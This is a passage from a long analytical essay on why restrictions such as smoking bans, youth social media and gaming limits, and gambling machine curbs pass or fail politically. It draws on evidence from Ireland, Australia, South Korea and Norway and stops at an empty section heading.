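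The main opponents were the publicans' associations, which had sympathisers in the cabinet. They said that the ban would ruin trade and that enforcing it would endanger pub staff. Howell's *Smoke-free bars in Ireland*, an enthusiastic account by a public health doctor, reports that after the ban began on 29 March 2004, inspectors made 26,627 visits in six months and found 94% compliance. It also reports that complaints to a public telephone line fell from 1,524 in the first month to 145 in September, and that the authorities needed to prosecute only 11 of about 7,000 bars.

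Publicans claimed that sales had fallen 15% to 25%. In official figures for the first nine months, sales fell 3.8% in value and 5.8% in volume. Bar sales had already fallen 15% in volume between 2001 and the start of the ban, so much of the drop would probably have happened without it. The ban may still have kept some customers away. After it began, 41% of Irish smokers said they went to pubs less often than a year earlier, compared with 21% of smokers in the United Kingdom, which had no ban yet.

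Ireland's health results are more convincing than California's. Allwright, Paul and colleagues (2005), in *Legislation for smoke-free workplaces and health of bar workers in Ireland*, tested the saliva of non-smoking bar staff for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. Over a year that spanned the start of the ban, the typical level fell by 80% in the Republic and by 20% in Northern Ireland, where smoking in pubs was still legal. The share of staff with coughs or other respiratory symptoms fell from 65% to 49% in the Republic and stayed at 45% in the North. The staff were volunteers who knew about the ban, which may have affected how they reported symptoms but is very unlikely to have affected their cotinine levels. The cotinine comparison included only 20 people from Northern Ireland.

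### What Irish smokers thought before and after

Fong, Hyland and colleagues, in *Reductions in tobacco smoke pollution and increases in support*, interviewed 769 Irish smokers and 416 British ones shortly before the ban and again eight or nine months after it began. They asked whether anyone had been smoking when the respondent last visited a pub or restaurant, or at the respondent's workplace in the past month. They also asked whether smoking should be allowed throughout each kind of place, in some areas or not at all.

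| | Irish smokers who reported smoking there | UK smokers who reported smoking there | Irish smokers who wanted a total ban there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pubs | 98% before, 5% after | 98% before, 97% after | 13% before, 46% after |
| Restaurants | 85% before, 3% after | 78% before, 62% after | 45% before, 77% after |
| Workplaces | 62% before, 14% after | 37% before, 34% after | 43% before, 67% after |

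Support for smoking bans rose more in Ireland than in the United Kingdom for every kind of place, so a general shift in opinion across both countries can't explain all of the increase in Ireland.

Support for the ban among Irish smokers varied with the wording of the question. When they could only support or oppose a total ban in pubs, 64% supported it, compared with 25% of smokers in the United Kingdom. When Fong and colleagues asked the same Irish smokers for an overall verdict on the law, 83% called it good or very good. Before the ban, nearly 40% of smokers in a government-commissioned poll supported the proposal for bars and restaurants, but only 13% in Fong's survey wanted a total ban in pubs. Many smokers probably would have preferred a smoking room but did not object much to going outside.

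The survey can't show that concern for bar staff changed smokers' minds. Nearly half of those still smoking said the law had made them more likely to quit, which suggests that some liked it because it might help them do so. Others may have expected chaos and been relieved when it didn't come. The change outlasted the law's novelty, at least in France, where *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law* found that smokers' support for smoke-free workplaces rose from 42% before the law to 54% a year after it and 69% after five years.

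### A cigarette that harms only its smoker

It seems unlikely that California's or Ireland's legislature would have banned indoor smoking if smoke had harmed only smokers. A California restaurant worker would have had no compensation claim, and Irish unions would have had no members to protect from other people's smoke. Governments had known since the 1950s and 1960s that smoking killed smokers, and they mostly responded with warnings, taxes and advertising limits.

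Smokeless tobacco produces no smoke for anyone else to breathe, yet Ireland banned it in the 1980s, well before it banned smoking in pubs. But hardly anyone in Ireland used it, so the ban gave few people reason to object. Harm to bystanders may matter mainly when a government wants to restrict a popular product.

Motorcycle helmet laws offer another test, since a rider without a helmet endangers almost nobody else. An American law of 1966 let the federal government withhold road money from states that did not require helmets, and 47 states required them by 1975. Congress removed the threat in 1976, and within a few years about half of the states had repealed their laws or narrowed them, usually to young riders. Supporters could still argue that injured riders cost the public money. A federal court had upheld Massachusetts's law in 1972 partly because the public pays to pick up and treat them.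 Many legislatures evidently didn't find that reason strong enough to keep their laws.

American states adopted many of their motorcycle helmet laws under financial pressure, so some states might have repealed any unpopular rule once the pressure ended. Britain has required helmets since 1973. A law can therefore last even if the behavior it restricts doesn't harm bystanders, although American experience suggests that such a law is easier to attack.

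### Smokers as a shrinking minority

A rival explanation is that too few smokers were left to defeat the ban. About half of adults in Western democracies smoked in the mid-twentieth century, but only 27% of Irish adults did by the time of the ban. *Five reasons why some countries are so lax at regulating smoking* (Cairney 2014) lists the decline in smokers among the causes of strict tobacco control. The decline is also partly a result of tobacco control, because each new rule leaves fewer smokers to oppose the next one.

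The number of smokers alone does not explain the timing of the bans well. Britain's smoking rate had fallen to 27% by 1994, about the same as Ireland's when its ban began in 2004, but Scotland's ban did not begin until 2006 and England's until 2007. Small minorities can also defeat restrictions. American motorcyclists were a much smaller share of voters than smokers, and they got many helmet laws repealed.

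In 15 European Union states over two decades, economic modernisation, economic interest groups and domestic politics all affected how fully governments adopted tobacco controls. Pressure from the EU encouraged adoption, while corporatism, or policymaking through bargaining between government and organised interests, slowed it. These results concern tobacco policy as a whole, so they can't isolate the effect of second-hand smoke on indoor bans.

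The most likely explanation combines the two. Falling smoking rates left a large majority with nothing to lose from a ban, and evidence of harm to bystanders gave that majority and the unions a reason to demand one. This explains why smoking bans passed as workplace safety laws and why legislators could defend them to smokers.

*Political dynamics promoting the incremental regulation of secondhand smoke*, a study of New South Wales, observes that bars seem to have been the last places covered wherever governments passed smoke-free laws, even though their staff breathed the most smoke. If harm to bystanders had decided the matter, bar staff should have been among the first protected. The study attributes the delay to the hospitality industry, which tobacco companies often backed.

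## Age limits and the politics of protecting children

A 15-year-old who plays games until three in the morning harms mainly herself, so the argument that led to smoke-free bars, that smoking harms bystanders, doesn't apply to her. Most adults would restrict her gaming anyway, because they doubt that a child can weigh one more game against being tired at school the next day.

The political condition for these age limits is that the users they restrict are too young to vote, while many of the people who want the limits can. A minimum age of 16 for social media meets this condition, but the American drinking age of 21 doesn't quite, because drinkers aged 18 to 20 can vote against politicians who support the limit.

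Children are weak opponents of an age limit partly because they grow out of it. Noah Jones was 15 when he joined a court challenge to Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s. McGuirk (2026) reports in *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* that by the hearing in November 2026 he had turned 16, so the ban no longer applied to him. He was also no longer a plaintiff, because he might have had to pay legal costs if the case failed. He can't vote until he is 18, and by then he will have little personal reason to care about the ban.

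### Why these rules pass easily

Adults who vote for an age limit can still use the product themselves. In a British survey by the polling company Savanta, 76% of parents agreed that the minimum age for social media should be at least 16. Only 29% of people aged 10 to 21 supported a full ban for under-16s. Among those aged 16 to 21, whom the ban wouldn't affect, support was 40%.

Parents may also prefer a law to a house rule. The experiments with American college students suggested that social media is a collective trap, and a parent who takes one child off Snapchat cuts her off from friends who are still on it. A law that removes them all together avoids this problem. Just before Australia's ban began, the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed parents of children aged 10 to 15. According to its report, *Early days, early insights* (2026), 22.6% felt pressure to conform to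 what other parents allowed, and 27.7% worried that their child would be left out. Far more, 68.6%, supported the ban, so many must have had other reasons. About half said the ban made them feel supported as parents, perhaps because it is easier to tell a 13-year-old that something is illegal than that her parents disapprove.

A legislature can please these parents without settling how the rule will work. In July 2026 the French parliament approved a ban on social networks for under-15s. It specifies no enforcement authority, penalty or method of checking ages, according to the law firm Reed Smith, and some members of parliament consider it merely symbolic.

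### Why they are hard to enforce

A website can't look at the customer as a shopkeeper can, so it needs age assurance, which means any method of checking or estimating a user's age. It can ask for a date of birth, which stops only children who give their real one. It can ask for an identity document, which is more reliable but creates a record of who its users are. It can also estimate a user's age from a selfie.

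Estimates go wrong most often near the limit. Suppose, as an invented example, that a program guesses ages from photographs, and that its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years. The share of people who get in depends on the estimated age the company requires:

| Actual age | Gets in if the estimate must be at least 16 | Gets in if the estimate must be at least 18 |
|---|---|---|
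| 14 | 16% | 2% |
| 15 | 31% | 7% |
| 17 | 69% | 31% |
| 20 | 98% | 84% |

With the lower cutoff, nearly a third of 15-year-olds get in on the first attempt. If every attempt were independent, two thirds would get in within three attempts. The real figure would be lower because the same face tends to produce the same error, but retries still let more of them in. In Australia, tech companies let users retry the checks repeatedly, according to Reuters' *Australia PM* (2026).

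The higher cutoff stops most 15-year-olds, but it also turns away 16% of 20-year-olds until they prove their age some other way. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) sets out two requirements for such checks. They should block forbidden access or make it much harder, and their side effects should not be disproportionate. Meeting the first requirement makes the second harder to meet, and some of the side effects fall on adults. Voters can tell a pollster they support an age limit without giving anything up, but enforcing it takes some of their time and privacy.

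Children can also use an older brother's or a parent's account. Some parents help, and LifeLab, a health education programme at the University of Southampton, lists this among the widely known ways round age limits. A parent can support the limit for children in general and still think their own child is sensible enough to be an exception.

### South Korea's midnight curfew

In 2011 South Korea's National Assembly amended the Youth Protection Act to make online game companies shut out players under 16 between midnight and 6 a.m. The rule, often called the Cinderella law, took effect that November. Its supporters feared that children were losing sleep to games and becoming addicted to them.

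Children in South Korea could get around age limits on online games by entering a parent's resident registration number, if they knew it, instead of their own. Game sites already asked new users for this national identity number, which includes a date of birth, so enforcement should have been easier there than almost anywhere else.

Game companies challenged the curfew in the Constitutional Court, as did a group of young people and parents. They argued that it violated children's freedom, parents' right to raise their children as they choose, and companies' freedom to do business. In April 2014 the court upheld the law by seven votes to two. The majority considered it a proportionate way to protect children's health because it applied only to under-16s and only for six hours a night.

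The curfew had disappointingly little effect on sleep. Researchers used national surveys to compare teenagers under the curfew with slightly older ones, and found differences of at most a few minutes a day in internet use and sleep. Internet use fell slightly soon after the curfew began, but the fall did not last. The surveys don't show how many children obeyed the curfew but watched videos instead, so they are better evidence about sleep than about compliance.

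The curfew applied mainly to computer games. The government exempted phone games at the start, when fewer children had smartphones, and it kept renewing the exemption. As children moved to phones, the law covered less and less of what they played at night.

A dispute over Minecraft, a building game popular with young children, hastened the end of the curfew. In 2021 Microsoft was moving Minecraft players to the account system of its Xbox console. It had restricted those accounts in South Korea to adults to comply with the curfew, so the move would have barred children from the game at any hour. Players and parents protested. The government announced in August that it would abolish the curfew, parliament repealed it in November, and it ended on 1 January 2022. A voluntary scheme remained, which lets parents or children ask a game company to block access during hours they choose.

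### Eight days in Canberra

Australia's government introduced its social media bill on 21 November 2024. A Senate committee gave the public 24 hours to comment and asked people to limit submissions to one or two pages. It received 15,000 submissions and reported on 26 November, according to Cliffipedia's *Online Safety Amendment*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 102 votes to 13 and the Senate by 34 to 19, the Associated Press reported. Parliament completed the bill's passage on 29 November, eight days after its introduction.

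The law took effect on 10 December 2025. It requires social media companies to take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from having accounts. In eSafety's view, it covers Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Companies can be fined, but children and parents can't. Children may still see whatever a platform shows without a login. Associated Press' *Australia argues in court that social media ban is needed* (2026) explains that, for privacy reasons, companies may not demand government identity documents. This rules out the most intrusive kind of check for adults, which is also the one children would find hardest to get around.

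*Stronger powers and double the penalties for world-leading social media law*, by Prime Minister Albanese and Communications Minister Wells, reports that companies had removed, deactivated or restricted more than 5 million accounts within about six months. This is a lot for a country of 28 million people. Surveys of children are more informative than this count, though, because one child can have accounts on several platforms, including some she has forgotten, and can open a new one after losing the old one.

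### What children told the regulator

eSafety questioned 803 children aged 10 to 15, along with a parent of each, shortly before the ban and again about three months after it began.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Children with their own account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
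| Children who thought most people their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents who supported the ban | 68.6% | 68.1% |

About 13% of the children had an account before the ban and none afterwards. Most of these children, 10% of the whole sample, still used a restricted platform without an account of their own. Only 3% had lost their accounts and stopped using the platforms. Another 5% had gained an account since the first survey.

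Few children needed much skill to keep an account. Half of those who still had one said that a platform hadn't asked them to confirm their age. Among them, 37.1% had an account that listed them as 16 or older, and 18.2% said that the age check had got their age wrong. Only 7.4% had used a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country. Parents had helped 10.9% get round the restriction, and 4.1% said that a parent had reported their account but the platform hadn't removed it. More parents might help their children get round the restriction if the checks became harder to pass.

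The survey can't show how much of the change the ban caused. It had no comparison group and relied on children's reports of their own behaviour. The first round also took place near the end of the Australian school year, when children's routines were about to change. eSafety warns that the results don't establish whether any company broke the law or what the ban's long-term effects will be.

Sleep quality, self-esteem and wellbeing hadn't changed after three months, and 65.4% of the children said the ban hadn't affected them. This is weak evidence against the theory behind the ban, because so few children had stopped using social media. But even a well-enforced ban might not improve average mental health much. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* that research reviews have found only small associations between social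 media use and adolescent mental health.

The ban may also have made some children slightly less safe. Among parents whose children had recently used social media, the share who didn't know about that use rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. Children may have become more secretive, or parents may have assumed that the law was working. LifeLab warns that platforms might make a similar mistake and reduce their protections for young users because they assume those users have gone.

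### The comparison at age 16

In a second study, *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (BMJ, 2026), Barnes, Hall and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the law. They questioned 436 adolescents aged 12 to 16 before the ban and 408 of them again about three months after it began.

The main test compared adolescents just under 16 with those just over. A teenager two months short of her 16th birthday is much like one two months past it, except that the ban applies only to the younger one. If the ban reduces social media use, that use should jump at exactly 16. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, needs no random assignment but relies heavily on the people close to the cutoff.

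Barnes and colleagues found no clear jump in daily use at the cutoff. They estimated a gap of 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other, which includes almost any possible effect, even that of a very successful ban. The estimate was based on 49 adolescents below the cutoff and 38 above it. The researchers had planned the sample to detect a gap of 45 points, so they would probably have missed a smaller one.

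The design also tests the ban where it is likely to be weakest, because a selfie check is least able to catch somebody who is nearly 16. It provides little evidence of how the ban affects 13-year-olds.

The simpler figures are slightly more favourable to the ban. Among those aged 14 or 15 at the second survey, the share using social media every day fell from 78% before the ban to 69% afterwards, while among those aged 16 or over it rose from 80% to 89%. The gap between the groups grew from about 2 points to 20. A partly effective ban could explain this, but so could chance or a new reluctance among under-16s to admit to daily use. Barnes and colleagues did not treat the comparison as a test of the law.

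More than 85% of the under-16s had used a restricted platform in the week before the second survey, which is close to eSafety's figure. The most common check they reported was a question about their age. In a BMJ commentary quoted in Psychiatric News' *Despite Australia's Ban, Youth Still Use Social Media Daily*, the researcher Amrit Kaur Purba concludes that a legislature can pass a restriction without anyone enforcing it.

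Both studies also included questions about AI chatbots, in case children turned to them when they lost social media. eSafety found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots, assistants or companions. In the BMJ study, between 23% and 40% of each age group said they had spent less time with AI companions since the ban, and between 8% and 12% said they had spent more. This is mildly reassuring, but few children had left social media, so the ban had freed little time for them to spend on chatbots.

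### Bigger fines

On 27 June 2026 the government said it would double the maximum fine from A$49.5 million to A$99 million. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 1 July, two days after its introduction, according to Digital Policy Alert's *House of Representatives passed Online Safety Amendment*. The bill also lets eSafety demand evidence from the platforms and other companies, such as app stores and age-check providers.

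News reports in November disagreed about whether the higher fine was in force. AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026) reports that the government had doubled the fine, while the Associated Press still gave A$49.5 million. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) gives a third figure, A$109.2 million, from eSafety's guidance. Australian law sets fines in penalty units, and A$49.5 million was 150,000 units at A$330 each. Doubling that to 300,000 units at A$364 each gives exactly A$109.2 million, so the doubling is probably in force and the value of a unit has probably risen.

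Sadler notes in *Sweeping changes to under-16 social media ban as maximum penalty doubled* that the government had not fined any platform when it announced the increase. eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and by November the government said it was preparing a lawsuit. The size of the fine may matter less than the requirement that platforms take "reasonable steps" to keep children out. eSafety can't win just by showing that children still have accounts, because it also needs evidence about what the company did to prevent this. If age checks fail because the technology is poor, a company can still argue that it took reasonable steps.

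### The High Court challenge

Reddit and the Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group, asked Australia's High Court to strike down the law. Seven judges heard the case on 3 and 4 November 2026. The constitution has no general right to free speech, but the court has long held that it implies a freedom of political communication. The judges have to weigh the burden on that freedom against the harm the law is meant to prevent.

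Perry Herzfeld, for Reddit, called the ban a "very profound restriction on political debate", because under-16s can no longer post or reply on the main platforms. He also called it inept, since it did not cover gaming sites and did nothing about content that children can see without logging in. He argued that if the government was worried about particular features of social media, it should regulate those, as California has tried to do. More respondents to LifeLab's survey in Britain supported restrictions on features (81%) than a minimum age for signing up (46%).

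Australian government lawyers named seven risks to children from the design of social media platforms, including addictive use, lost sleep, depression and disordered eating. One of them, Stephen Lloyd, called the law's burden on political communication "indirect and modest", according to Reuters' *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step* (2026), and said the law did not single out any political view. He told the judges it was unclear whether children were still getting onto platforms because age checks were weak or because platforms had failed to use them.

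The more easily children get round the ban, the less it restricts their speech, which helps the government's case, but the less it protects them too. Reddit, meanwhile, has to show that a law most children get round still seriously restricts them. The court adjourned without ruling, and a decision will probably take months.

### The comparison with drinking ages

The government has likened the social media ban to minimum drinking ages (iTnews, *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*, 2026). Teenagers drink despite those laws, but few people conclude that shops should be allowed to sell them alcohol. An age limit that many children break may still lead some to start later, and it gives parents a standard to point to.

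On this view, three months is far too early to judge. eSafety counts a change in social norms as a medium- to long-term outcome, but there are some early signs of one. The share of children who thought people their age without social media were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%, and the share of parents who felt pressure to conform fell from 22.6% to 17.3%. Beliefs like these matter in a collective trap because a child loses less by staying off a platform if she thinks her friends have left too.

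But most of her friends hadn't left. The share of children who believed that most children use social media fell by 11 points, while the share who had recently used a restricted platform fell by about four. eSafety acknowledges that publicity may have changed perceptions more than losing accounts did. If so, those perceptions could change back as children notice who is still online. Irish smokers came to support the pub ban after seeing it work. Australian parents haven't seen their ban work in the same way, and their support for it has stayed level.

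The comparison is also weak on privacy. A barman glances at a driving licence and hands it back, and he doesn't ask a 50-year-old for one. An online platform has to check or estimate everyone's age to identify the children, and its checks may leave a record.

The Institute of Public Affairs' *Coercive new powers for eSafety to enforce u16 social media ban* (2026) accuses the government of following a bad law with more coercive powers so that the regulator can go on "regulatory fishing expeditions." Noah Jones called the ban a step towards censorship. His mother, Renee Jones, said she was "fiercely afraid" of what social media does to young people but thought the ban would leave them ignorant of how to handle it.

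Much of the dispute depends on whether better checks would work. Barnes and colleagues cite evidence that use of pornographic websites in the United Kingdom fell by 30% to 50% after age checks began. VPN subscriptions also rose, in some cases by more than 1,000%, so some of the missing visitors had probably become harder to count. Pornography is also easier to give up than a group chat that includes all of one's classmates. Still, the British figures suggest that Australia hasn't yet tested what a platform could achieve with serious effort. Such a test would burden adults more than the present ban does.

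### When parents stop wanting the rule

Parents' voting power helps explain why Australia's bill passed in eight days and why support for the ban held steady while most children kept using the platforms. Parents lose very little when such a law fails, and may not notice that it has.

The fact that parents can vote and children can't doesn't explain why South Korea repealed its curfew, because that was as true in 2021 as in 2011. But by then children had moved to phones, the curfew's benefits had proved tiny, and some parents saw that the rule was about to stop eight-year-olds from playing Minecraft even in the afternoon.

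## Who loses money, and how gambling machines were or were not curbed

South Korean parents turned against the gaming curfew even though they had no money at stake. Gambling machines are harder to restrict because many people who never play them depend on income from players' losses. A limit on the machines passes only if the people who would lose income lack the political power to stop it, or if someone replaces enough of that income.

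### Why the side with less at stake can win

The American economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group often beats a large one that has more at stake in total. In a hypothetical country where 1,000 venues own gambling machines, a proposed limit would cost each venue 100,000 a year and leave each of 5 million voters 40 better off. In total, the voters would gain 200 million and the venues would lose 100 million.

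If a day of lobbying raises a person's chance of getting his way by one percentage point, which is a generous assumption, that day is worth 1,000 to a venue owner and 0.40 to a voter. The voter will not lobby even if he fully agrees with the proposal, especially since he gets his 40 anyway if other people do the lobbying.

A venue owner is also tempted to let the other 999 pay for the campaign. Olson argued that successful groups usually solve this problem by giving their members something outsiders can't have. A trade association, for example, can offer cheap insurance or legal advice and spend part of its membership fees on lobbying, but five million voters have no such association.

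We can use Olson's argument to identify which side starts with the advantage, but not to predict who will win. It leaves out people who campaign out of anger, and it makes the American car safety laws of the 1960s, which Wilson used as an example, look almost impossible.

### Three kinds of loser

The companies that make or run gambling machines stand to lose the most from a limit, but voters rarely feel sorry for them. Charities, sports clubs and other local bodies may also depend on the proceeds, and they can argue that a limit will close children's football teams. The state loses revenue too, and the finance minister can object from within the cabinet. Lost alcohol revenue was one reason American politicians ended Prohibition.

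People who receive gambling money may also stop criticising gambling. Adams (2004), in *Minimising the impact of gambling in the subtle degradation of democratic systems*, describes a hypothetical psychologist whose small studies the racing industry pays for. The industry offers him a much larger grant and asks for some control over what he publishes. Without being bribed, he gradually chooses topics that don't put the next grant at risk. The story is plausible, but Adams offers such scenarios as illustrations, and they don't show how often this happens.

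### Norway's charity machines

In 2001 Norway had about 19,000 slot machines in places such as grocery stores and bus stations. According to *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021), more than 100 private companies operated them. They did so on behalf of charities and other good causes, which held the licences. Under rules from 2000, the good cause received at least 40% of each machine's surplus, the owner of the premises at most 20% and the operator at most 40%, according to the EFTA Surveillance Authority (2009), which polices European trade rules in Norway.

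So all three recipients earned more when players lost more. Players' losses on the machines rose from 2.5 billion kroner in 2001 to 5.3 billion, or about €660 million, in 2005. The machines were one of the main sources of income for Norwegian charities, according to an AFP report carried by Medindia.

In *Why Restrict?* (2018), Anita Borch reconstructed the politics from interviews with 13 people who were involved or watched closely. The justice ministry proposed limits in 1998. After heavy lobbying by the charities and operators, parliament sent the proposal back with an order to protect the charities' income. The culture minister, Valgerd Svarstad Haugland, tried again in 2002, and the charities and operators objected again.

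She then changed the plan so that Norsk Tipping, the state-owned lottery company, would get a monopoly on gambling machines and share its surplus with the ten charities that had the most to lose. The charities accepted, and Parliament passed the law in June 2003. The operators, who were offered nothing, sued, and the case delayed the ban until the Supreme Court gave its judgment on 26 June 2007 (Norges Høyesterett, *HR-2007-01144-A*, 2007). The private machines disappeared within days.

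In a later debate in the Stortinget, Norway's parliament, a committee member from Svarstad Haugland's party recalled that members had agreed to compensation when they created the monopoly. According to the Norwegian government's fact sheet *Frivillighetsmilliard* (2007), 18% of Norsk Tipping's surplus would go to humanitarian and similar organisations from 2009. The ten charities would receive 14.8 percentage points of that, including 6.3 for the Red Cross.

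That money would come from sport and culture, which had each received half of the surplus. Sport's share would fall to 45.5% and culture's to 36.5%. To avoid making new enemies, the government took an extra billion kroner from Norsk Tipping's investment fund for 2008 and 2009, partly to keep up the existing recipients' income.

Even so, the compensation covered far less than the good causes had lost. These causes, including sports clubs, had received about 1.8 billion kroner from the machines in 2006. The fact sheet lists payments to the former recipients of 500 million for 2008, roughly a quarter of the 2006 amount, and 925 million for 2009, roughly half. The payments were this low partly because the government based them on machine income from the start of the decade, before the biggest growth. The charities had kept collecting from the old machines during four years of litigation, which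 must have made the deal easier to accept.

### What happened to the gambling

Norway restricted the machines in stages. It banned banknote slots in July 2006, so that players had to use coins, and removed the machines a year later. The Norwegian Gaming and Foundation Authority's *Norske pengespel* (2008) gives players' losses, after winnings, in millions of kroner:

| | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
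| Slot machines | 5,290 | 4,413 | 1,982 |
| Norsk Tipping's main games | 3,989 | 4,131 | 4,441 |
| Commercially run bingo | 462 | 559 | 856 |
| Horse betting | 959 | 944 | 1,056 |
| All licensed gambling | 11,684 | 10,935 | 9,277 |

Between 2006 and 2007, losses on slot machines fell by about 2.4 billion kroner, and losses on all licensed gambling fell by about 1.7 billion. At most a third of the money people stopped losing on slot machines therefore moved to other licensed games, and some of the growth in those games would have happened anyway. Bingo grew fastest, mainly because bingo halls had their own machines.

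These figures leave out foreign gambling websites, where the authority estimated that Norwegians bet at least 6.3 billion kroner in 2007. That amount can't simply be added to the table, which counts losses rather than bets. Engebø and colleagues used surveys of about 28,000 people to see how many gambled on each product. The share who had played slot machines in the past year fell from 18.7% in 2005–2007 to 1.5% in 2008–2013, while the share using foreign sites rose only from 3.6% to 4.2%. Response rates were low (about 10% in 2010), and heavy gamblers may be especially hard to reach, but a fall that large is probably real.

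Norsk Tipping brought machines back, mainly from 2009, but only about a fifth as many as before. Players needed a personal card, which let the company enforce a loss limit that nobody could opt out of. They could also set lower limits or exclude themselves, so the new machines were partly a commitment device, a way for people to bind their own later choices.

Calls to Norway's gambling helpline fell after the banknote ban and again after the removal of the old machines (Rossow, 2014, *Gambling and gambling regulation in Norway*). They rose when the new machines arrived, but not to their earlier level. Rossow warns that calls may also have fallen because interest in the helpline faded after its launch.

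The evidence on addiction is weaker. Rossow reports that problem gambling among adults fell after the removal. But *Changes in Norwegian Gambling Habits and the Influence of the Ban*, from SINTEF, the research institute behind two of the surveys, reports no significant change in how common gambling problems were. Only a few people in a hundred have such problems, so a survey can easily miss a real fall or show one by chance. In follow-up interviews, about half of the slot machine players had cut down a lot or stopped gambling, while the other half gambled as much as before or more.

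Some of those who kept gambling moved to faster games. Norway's gaming authority, Lotteri- og stiftelsestilsynet, reported in 2008 that the number of people with serious problems was stable, but that their problems increasingly involved online games and the fastest licensed games. The ban clearly cut spending and probably helped many regular players, but it did much less for the most determined ones.

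### Compensation or monopoly?

Norway's restriction passed when the government offered both compensation and a state monopoly, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. The failed attempts provide a little evidence. In 1998 and 2002 the government proposed limits that offered the charities nothing in return, and the charities fought them. Later in 2002 it offered them a share of Norsk Tipping's surplus, and they stopped fighting. Røde Kors' *Høringsuttalelse* (2009), a joint letter from the Red Cross and the other nine charities to the culture ministry, says that they had supported its measures throughout the process, although they had opposed the limits proposed earlier in 2002. Borch concludes that parliament would probably not have passed the restriction without the deal.

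A monopoly alone doesn't seem to be enough. Sweden also had a state gambling company, and Borch cites a 2012 finding by Sweden's national auditor that the company seemed to use its position to protect itself from competition instead of tackling problem gambling.

The political scientist Carsten Jensen offers a rival explanation in *Money over misery*. He compares Norway with Denmark, which liberalised gambling, and concludes that politicians prioritise tackling addiction only when the state doesn't directly benefit from the gambling. In 1992 Norway pooled its lottery and betting money and divided it between sport, culture and research, and the treasury gave up its share. On this account, ministers could act against slot machines ten years later without causing a budget shortfall.

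Borch objects that the Norwegian state did have a financial interest, because the monopoly brought Norsk Tipping more money to hand out. The head of the gaming authority told Borch that Norsk Tipping had started the push for a monopoly. One private operator claimed that the minister, Svarstad Haugland, had privately admitted wanting the money for the state, but this is second-hand and comes from someone whose industry she abolished. The operators did have a fair point about control, because the gaming authority had been developing a central system to monitor private machines and dropped it when the minister chose a monopoly.

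If Norsk Tipping started the push, Norway also had a concentrated interest in favor of the ban, which Olson's example leaves out. But Norsk Tipping's hope of gain can't explain why the charities changed sides. Compensation better explains the 2003 vote, although the monopoly provided the money and is the better explanation for why the machines came back.

Newspapers and protesters probably mattered less to the vote because they came later. VG's *Las Vegas i Norge* (2006) reports that the newspaper published more than 85 articles on slot machines that year, three years after parliament acted. The coverage and protests may have made it harder for politicians to back down while the court case continued.

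The arrangement has lasted, but sports bodies have come to depend on it. The share of Norsk Tipping's surplus that goes to sport rose from 33% in 1995 to 64% two decades later, and a clinician who treats gamblers told Borch that sports bodies constantly demanded more. The company has added online casino games, some of them similar to the old slot machines. SBC News' *Norsk Tipping resolves lottery dispute but can Norway's monopoly ever escape scrutiny* (2026) reports that the company also reached a settlement with almost 17,000 customers whom it had accidentally left out of a draw.

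### Australia's clubs

Australia's gambling machines, or "pokies", had more sympathetic owners. In New South Wales, most belonged to non-profit clubs, many of them founded for former soldiers or rugby league fans. The clubs spent some of the takings on cheap meals, bowling greens and junior sport. Because the operator and the local good cause were the same organisation, a government couldn't pay the good cause and abandon the operator, as Norway's did.

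The push for limits came out of the August 2010 election, which left neither main party with a majority. Julia Gillard's Labor Party needed the support of independent members to stay in government, and one of them, Andrew Wilkie from Tasmania, asked for mandatory pre-commitment on gambling machines. Players would have to set a limit on their losses in advance, and the machine would lock them out when they reached it. Gillard agreed to have a scheme in place by 2014.

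The clubs had good reason to fear the limits. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had estimated in 2010 that people with gambling problems accounted for around 40% of spending on the machines. If the limits worked as intended, those players would keep much of that money.

The clubs and hotels announced a campaign with a reported budget of A$20 million. In advertisements, they called the plan un-Australian and said people would need a "licence to punt". They concentrated on Labor members in marginal seats, using posters that named or pictured the local member to ask why he or she wasn't standing up for the community.

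This was a good use of their money. If a party holds a seat by 2,000 votes, 1,001 people switching to the main rival will change the result, and a large suburban club has many more members than that. National polls generally found that most people supported limits, but a Labor member with a small majority had to worry about the few hundred people angry enough to change their vote over the issue. The supporters of limits were mostly like Olson's voter with 40 to gain.

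In November 2011 Peter Slipper, a member of the opposition, became Speaker, which gave Labor an extra vote in the House and made it less dependent on Wilkie. Two months later Gillard dropped the deal, saying that the House wouldn't pass it, and instead proposed a trial in Canberra, which never took place. Wilkie withdrew his support for her government. In late 2012 Parliament passed a much weaker law that let players choose whether to set a limit, and a new conservative government repealed most of it in 2014.

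It isn't clear how much of this the clubs caused. Gillard might have kept the promise if she had still needed Wilkie's vote, and she might have broken it even without the clubs' campaign. But the clubs had made her own members nervous, so she had an obvious reason to drop the plan once she no longer needed Wilkie. She never offered the clubs anything like the lasting share of revenue that won over the Norwegian Red Cross. State governments also stood to lose tax revenue from the machines if she kept her promise.

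Norway's experience doesn't show that a milder Australian law would have worked. *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling*, a review of research, cites a study of South Australia in which gambling revenue rose after the state reduced the number of machines in venues. If players use the remaining machines more, such a reduction can antagonize the clubs without helping anyone.

### American states as partners in sports betting

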